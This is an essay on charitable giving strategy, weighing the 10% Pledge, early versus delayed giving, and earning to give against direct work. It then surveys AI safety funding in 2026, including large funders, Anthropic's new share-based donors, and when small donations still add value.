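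For someone who earns $100,000 a year throughout a 35-year career, the table compares giving 10% every year with giving 30% for the first five years and nothing afterwards. It counts only the money expected to arrive in time.

| Yearly chance that gifts stop helping | 10% for 35 years | 30% for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | $204,000 | $140,000 |
| 10% | $97,000 | $123,000 |
| 20% | $50,000 | $101,000 |

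The two plans break even at about 7% a year. Above that, giving early does more good, even though the donor gives $150,000 in total instead of $350,000. The calculation leaves out rising pay, which makes it harder to give a lot at the start, and assumes that each dollar does equal good until the cut-off.

The 10% Pledge sets a minimum, so a pledger can give 30% now, but read literally, it still requires 10% in every later year. A Trial Pledge of 30% for five years would exactly match a plan to concentrate giving in the early years.

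Other donors might prefer to delay giving and invest the money, or spend it on training that raises their future income or usefulness. Vance noted that people in well-paid professions earn most of their money late in their careers. The participant who doubted in 2014 that donating would stay the best option thought a broad enough reading of the pledge could count investment in one's own skills toward it, but he was uncomfortable stretching it that far.

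A donor worried about AI who waits to give may give too late or never give at all. According to GWWC's attrition figures, many people who had publicly promised to give every year stopped within two or three years. A private plan to start at 45 is probably even less reliable. Putting the savings into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can only go to charity, would remove the temptation to keep them, but the money could still arrive too late.

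Giving heavily now is also risky because advanced AI may arrive later than forecast. Someone who empties their savings at 27 because they expect it by 32 could reach 40 with little money and a weaker career, while AI safety still needs funding. For most young donors who are unsure when advanced AI will arrive, it seems sensible to give more than 10% over the next few years while keeping enough savings to live on if it takes longer.

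## Giving or working directly once large funders arrived

People can take the 10% Pledge without changing careers, and 80,000 Hours' *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact* puts it first among the things they can do that way. Earning to give is more demanding, because it means choosing a job for its pay in order to donate a large part of it. A teacher who gives a tenth of her salary is a pledger but is not earning to give. If AI safety needs workers more than money, that is a reason against earning to give but not against keeping the pledge.

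### The case for earning to give, and the retreat from it

80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of Giving What We Can (GWWC) in 2011, became known for promoting earning to give. It argued that a trader who gives away half of a large salary can pay several charity workers, while someone who takes a charity job often displaces an applicant who would have done it nearly as well. If the trading firm would otherwise have hired someone who gives nothing, almost all the trader's donations are extra. Donors can also switch charities more easily than workers can switch careers.

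In July 2015 William MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, wrote that 80,000 Hours thought only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. He and three colleagues each estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should plan to do so, and their answers ranged from 10% to 20%. One reason he gave was that effective altruist organisations reported lacking good people more than money. Another was that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, planned to spend billions over 30 to 40 years and would need people to spend it well. Even AI safety, an extremely obscure field a couple of years earlier, had attracted millions from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. MacAskill regretted having promoted earning to give so heavily at first, since journalists and readers remembered little else.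 He also said the shortage of people might be temporary if small fields like AI safety found ways to use much more money.

In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn*, Wildeford (2015), then surnamed Hurford, instead suggested that 50%, or even 80%, of people should earn to give. This was partly because each person working at these organisations created so many opportunities to donate.

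### A break-even rule

Direct work does more good when a person's added value over the next-best hire exceeds the value of what that person would otherwise donate:

A > m × D

Here *A* is how much more, in dollars, the person would contribute each year than the next applicant, and *D* is the yearly donation. The multiplier *m* is how much good an extra donated dollar does compared with a dollar in an ordinary year. The table shows how large *A* has to be for someone who earns $200,000.

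| Value of an extra dollar | Donor gives 10% | Donor gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the usual (*m* = 0.5) | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Usual (*m* = 1) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Twice the usual (*m* = 2) | $40,000 | $200,000 |

Large funders lower *m* by paying for the best projects first, and they tend to raise *A*. An organisation with plenty of money and few good applicants may leave a post empty if a particular person doesn't take it, so that person adds the full value of the work minus the salary. When money limits hiring, the organisation turns good applicants away. The runner-up is then almost as good as the person hired, so *A* is small, and a $100,000 donation could pay for somebody the organisation would otherwise have rejected.

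Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours guessed in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that a year of work by someone active in effective altruism is worth between $50,000 and $500,000. This is the total value of the work, and applicants can rarely tell how much more they would add than the next candidate. Still, someone giving 10% of a $200,000 income could make up for the lost $20,000 in donations by being modestly better than that candidate, while someone giving half would have to be much better to make up for $100,000. People who kept the pledge after moving to a $100,000 charity job would still give $10,000, so in an ordinary year they would need to add $10,000 more than the next candidate if they had been giving 10%, or $90,000 more if they had been giving half.

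### The money arrives, and some of it disappears

Open Philanthropy granted about $30 million a year across all causes in 2014 and 2015, and between $200 million and $300 million a year by 2017. By July 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015. Good Ventures accounted for $22.5 billion of this, and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that did not exist in 2015, for another $16.5 billion. Todd attributed $0.5 billion, about 1% of the total, to GWWC's pledgers, after assuming that 80% of the $2.3 billion they had promised would never be donated.

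The number of people in the movement had not grown as fast as its funding. Todd counted about 7,400 active members and illustrated the imbalance with deliberately rough numbers. If donors employ 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, they spend $225 million a year. A fund of $50 billion can pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely, so donors would have to save the remaining $775 million or give it to people outside the movement.

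More than a third of the $46 billion was lost when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who led FTX, had taken the 10% Pledge in 2016, and in March 2022 the University of Oxford put him at the top of its list of significant pledgers, with a fortune of around $20 billion. Todd had warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%, but the actual loss was larger and came from fraud. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Charities that had relied on promised grants from FTX's Future Fund never got them, and some that had already received money had to return it.

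FTX's collapse pushed opinion about earning to give in two directions. Bankman-Fried had been the most famous example of earning to give, and his stated aim in founding FTX was to give most of the profits away. 80,000 Hours had advised since 2017 against jobs that do serious direct harm, even where the donations seem to outweigh it, and FTX gave people a vivid reason to take that advice seriously. The advice also applies to jobs at AI companies, for anyone who thinks those companies increase the risk that AI safety donations are meant to reduce.

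At the same time, each remaining dollar became more valuable, so *m* in the break-even rule went back up. By July 2023, people on the forum LessWrong were discussing the post "Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now". In March 2024 Ambitious Impact, which had specialised in starting charities, opened Founding to Give, a programme for people who wanted to start high-growth companies.

### AI safety funding in late 2026

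It has since come down again, probably by a lot. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. A $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

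The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the field's main funders, with rough guesses at their giving based on public information. These are the five largest. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving differs slightly from Coefficient Giving's own because the two cover different sets of grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
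| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Pledgers other than the very richest few probably give less than $4 million a year to AI safety, or about 0.2% of what these five expect to give.

The field now seems to lack people more than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own work, and it sees more promising projects than people to carry them out. The shortage is worst among grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI team, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. If the team hires one fewer, most of that money goes unspent for another year. By the break-even rule, a suitable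 candidate should take that job over almost any plan to donate.

But few people are suitable candidates. One commenter complained that organisations plead for applicants, thousands of clever people apply, and the organisations reject them all. Another observed that the recent graduates the team cited as successful hires had all been to Harvard or Oxford. Somebody who cannot get such a job has an *A* of zero for that work, no matter how badly the field needs grantmakers.

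In the same discussion, however, a commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and MATS, which trains researchers. A member of the Coefficient Giving team replied that good groups can have funding gaps for several reasons. They may want money from other donors, which is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's. Their extra work may be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. They may also have grown since their last grant, or be waiting for a grantmaker with time to look at them. In the last two cases, a donor who acts now can do a lot of good.

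### Anthropic's new donors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate sources of charitable money. The values below use the 23 November closing share price of $87.64.

| Source | Value | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Company's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for spending |
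| Staff pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Most staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Seven founders' promise of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | The promise is revocable and the founders have not chosen recipients |

Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. Much of the money may stay for years in donor-advised funds, which have no yearly payout requirement.

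Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the Public Benefit Fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, including to ease AI's effects on workers. If even 1% of the company fund and the staff money went to AI safety each year, that would be $1.4 billion, more than the field's largest funder was giving until recently.

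Several of these donors are pledgers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the 10% Pledge as a student, according to the GWWC memo *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) also names Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, and Amanda Askell, an Anthropic employee. Moskovitz has signed too. The pledge can't be credited with their fortunes or even with most of their giving. Amodei's promise of 80% goes far beyond a tenth of his income, and the two largest donors in GWWC's survey attributed none of the amount they gave to it. Bankman-Fried's pledge secured no money after his company failed.

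Gifts of Anthropic shares carry less legal risk for recipients than FTX's money did. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity team and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that courts would not claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. The shares could still lose most of their value before anyone donates them.

### Whether a small donor still adds anything

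Todd (2021), in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, argued that donors should consider what an extra dollar does rather than how much funding already exists. He thought that earning to give and donating to the Long-Term Future Fund probably did more good than the vast majority of careers, although many people doing it could do even more good by switching to direct work. Giving What We Can's *Value of longtermist donations* similarly argued that the field still had room for more funding, even though giving may have become less valuable relative to some careers.

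Todd illustrated this with invented numbers in a reply to a critic. In his example, the first $1 billion spent on existential risk achieves 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion achieves 100, and the $100 billion after that achieves 10. If donors already have $10 billion, small donors who add $1 million achieve 100 units per dollar. If a new billionaire adds $10 billion first, the small donors achieve 10, which is still worthwhile but a tenth as much as before. The arrival of Anthropic's donors could have a similar effect, though probably a smaller one, because new research organisations also create new things to fund.

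The main objection is that a small gift replaces a large funder's money. Todd considered a $1,000 donation to a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy supported. Either the centre has $1,000 more to spend, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less and spends that $1,000 on something nearly as good. Either way, the small donor does about as much good per dollar as the large one.

This works if the large funder has a fixed budget and spends all of it. A funder that pays for everything above a certain standard will keep the $1,000. So will one that has run out of staff time, as Coefficient Giving says it has in 2026. Todd expected large funders to lower their standards and spend the savings eventually, but that is little help to a donor who expects advanced AI within a few years. Giving to a group that Coefficient Giving would have fully funded anyway therefore looks much less valuable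 than it did in 2021. *Should effective altruists advise middle class small donors* (2023) quotes a broader objection from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that the charities effective altruists recommend would probably meet their funding needs without small donors.

Donors can worry about this too much. One commenter on *Despite billions of extra funding* ran a small organisation and found it harder to raise money once people assumed that everything in effective altruism was fully funded. That was more or less true only of the groups that Open Philanthropy supported. A small donor should look for groups that still need money, and the usual suggestions vary in quality.

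Independence is the best reason to give small amounts to AI safety in 2026. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer and receives money from Coefficient Giving, does not accept personal donations from employees of leading AI companies. As more of the field's money comes from Anthropic shares, such groups will need donors with no stake in the industry. Campaigners who want to stop or slow AI development need them even more. The head of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of turning her group down to serve Anthropic's interests. Whether or not that is true, people with fortunes in AI shares seem unlikely to be reliable donors to her group.

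Some funders also limit their share of a group's budget so that it doesn't come to depend on them. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's 2026 plans for its giving and careers fund said that it often pays no more than about half the operating costs of more established groups that promote effective giving, including GWWC. If a cap of half is what limits a grant, each dollar from other donors lets the funder add another.

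**Small and early grants.** A large foundation cannot investigate every request for $5,000. Todd suggested that donors help people they know and trust to change careers, attend graduate school or test an idea. Most pledgers lack the inside knowledge this takes, and pledgers have more competition than they did in 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund offers small grants to individuals and new projects, and BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, began making fast grants in 2026.

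Small donors once had a clearer advantage in speed. Large funders used to take months, but Coefficient Giving took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also says that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. In December 2025, Kaufman likewise concluded that it was better to give before Anthropic's donors do. A pledger who agrees has reason to bring donations forward, since even small gifts can keep a new group going until larger funders notice it.

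Many political campaigns cannot accept more than about $5,000 from one donor, so a billionaire's gift to a candidate may be no bigger than an engineer's. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had together given $401,250 to four candidates' campaigns. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000, more than his income that year, mostly to politics. The limits do not cover all political giving. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and a few thousand dollars is small by comparison. The pledge refers to organisations, so pledgers would need to check whether a gift to a candidate counts towards it.

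A small donation may do some of its good by encouraging other people to give. A contributor to *What's the role of donations* thought this was the main benefit of a typical pledger's giving. That may be true, but the effect is hard to measure, and it depends on other people believing that the donations themselves do good.

### Pledging while doing the work

Raising money is a weaker reason to pledge for someone who already works on AI safety. Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farm animals, said in its published collection of staff donations (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that he gives mostly as moral support because his own donations are tiny next to the grants he oversees. Several of his colleagues had nevertheless taken the 10% Pledge, and nearly all the gifts they described went to global health or animal charities.

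Todd pointed out that donating helps many people stay committed to doing good and shows others that they mean it, which are better reasons to sign the pledge than the sum involved. When an AI safety researcher living on a Coefficient Giving grant donates a tenth of her salary, she also turns a large funder's money into a small donor's, which she can give to a group that wants independent support. For a junior researcher on a low salary, though, a few months' savings are probably worth more to the field than a $5,000 gift if they allow her to leave a bad job or start something new.

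The pledge does not count the pay that people give up to take such jobs, though they may feel that they have already given this way. An engineer who moves from a $200,000 salary to $100,000 gives up five times what she would have donated under the pledge at her old salary. But most of the lost pay never reaches a charity. If the new employer would also have paid the runner-up $100,000, it saves nothing by hiring her and gains only from her better work, which the break-even rule already counts. If she accepts $70,000 for a job that pays $100,000, however, her employer has another $30,000 to spend, as if she had donated it.
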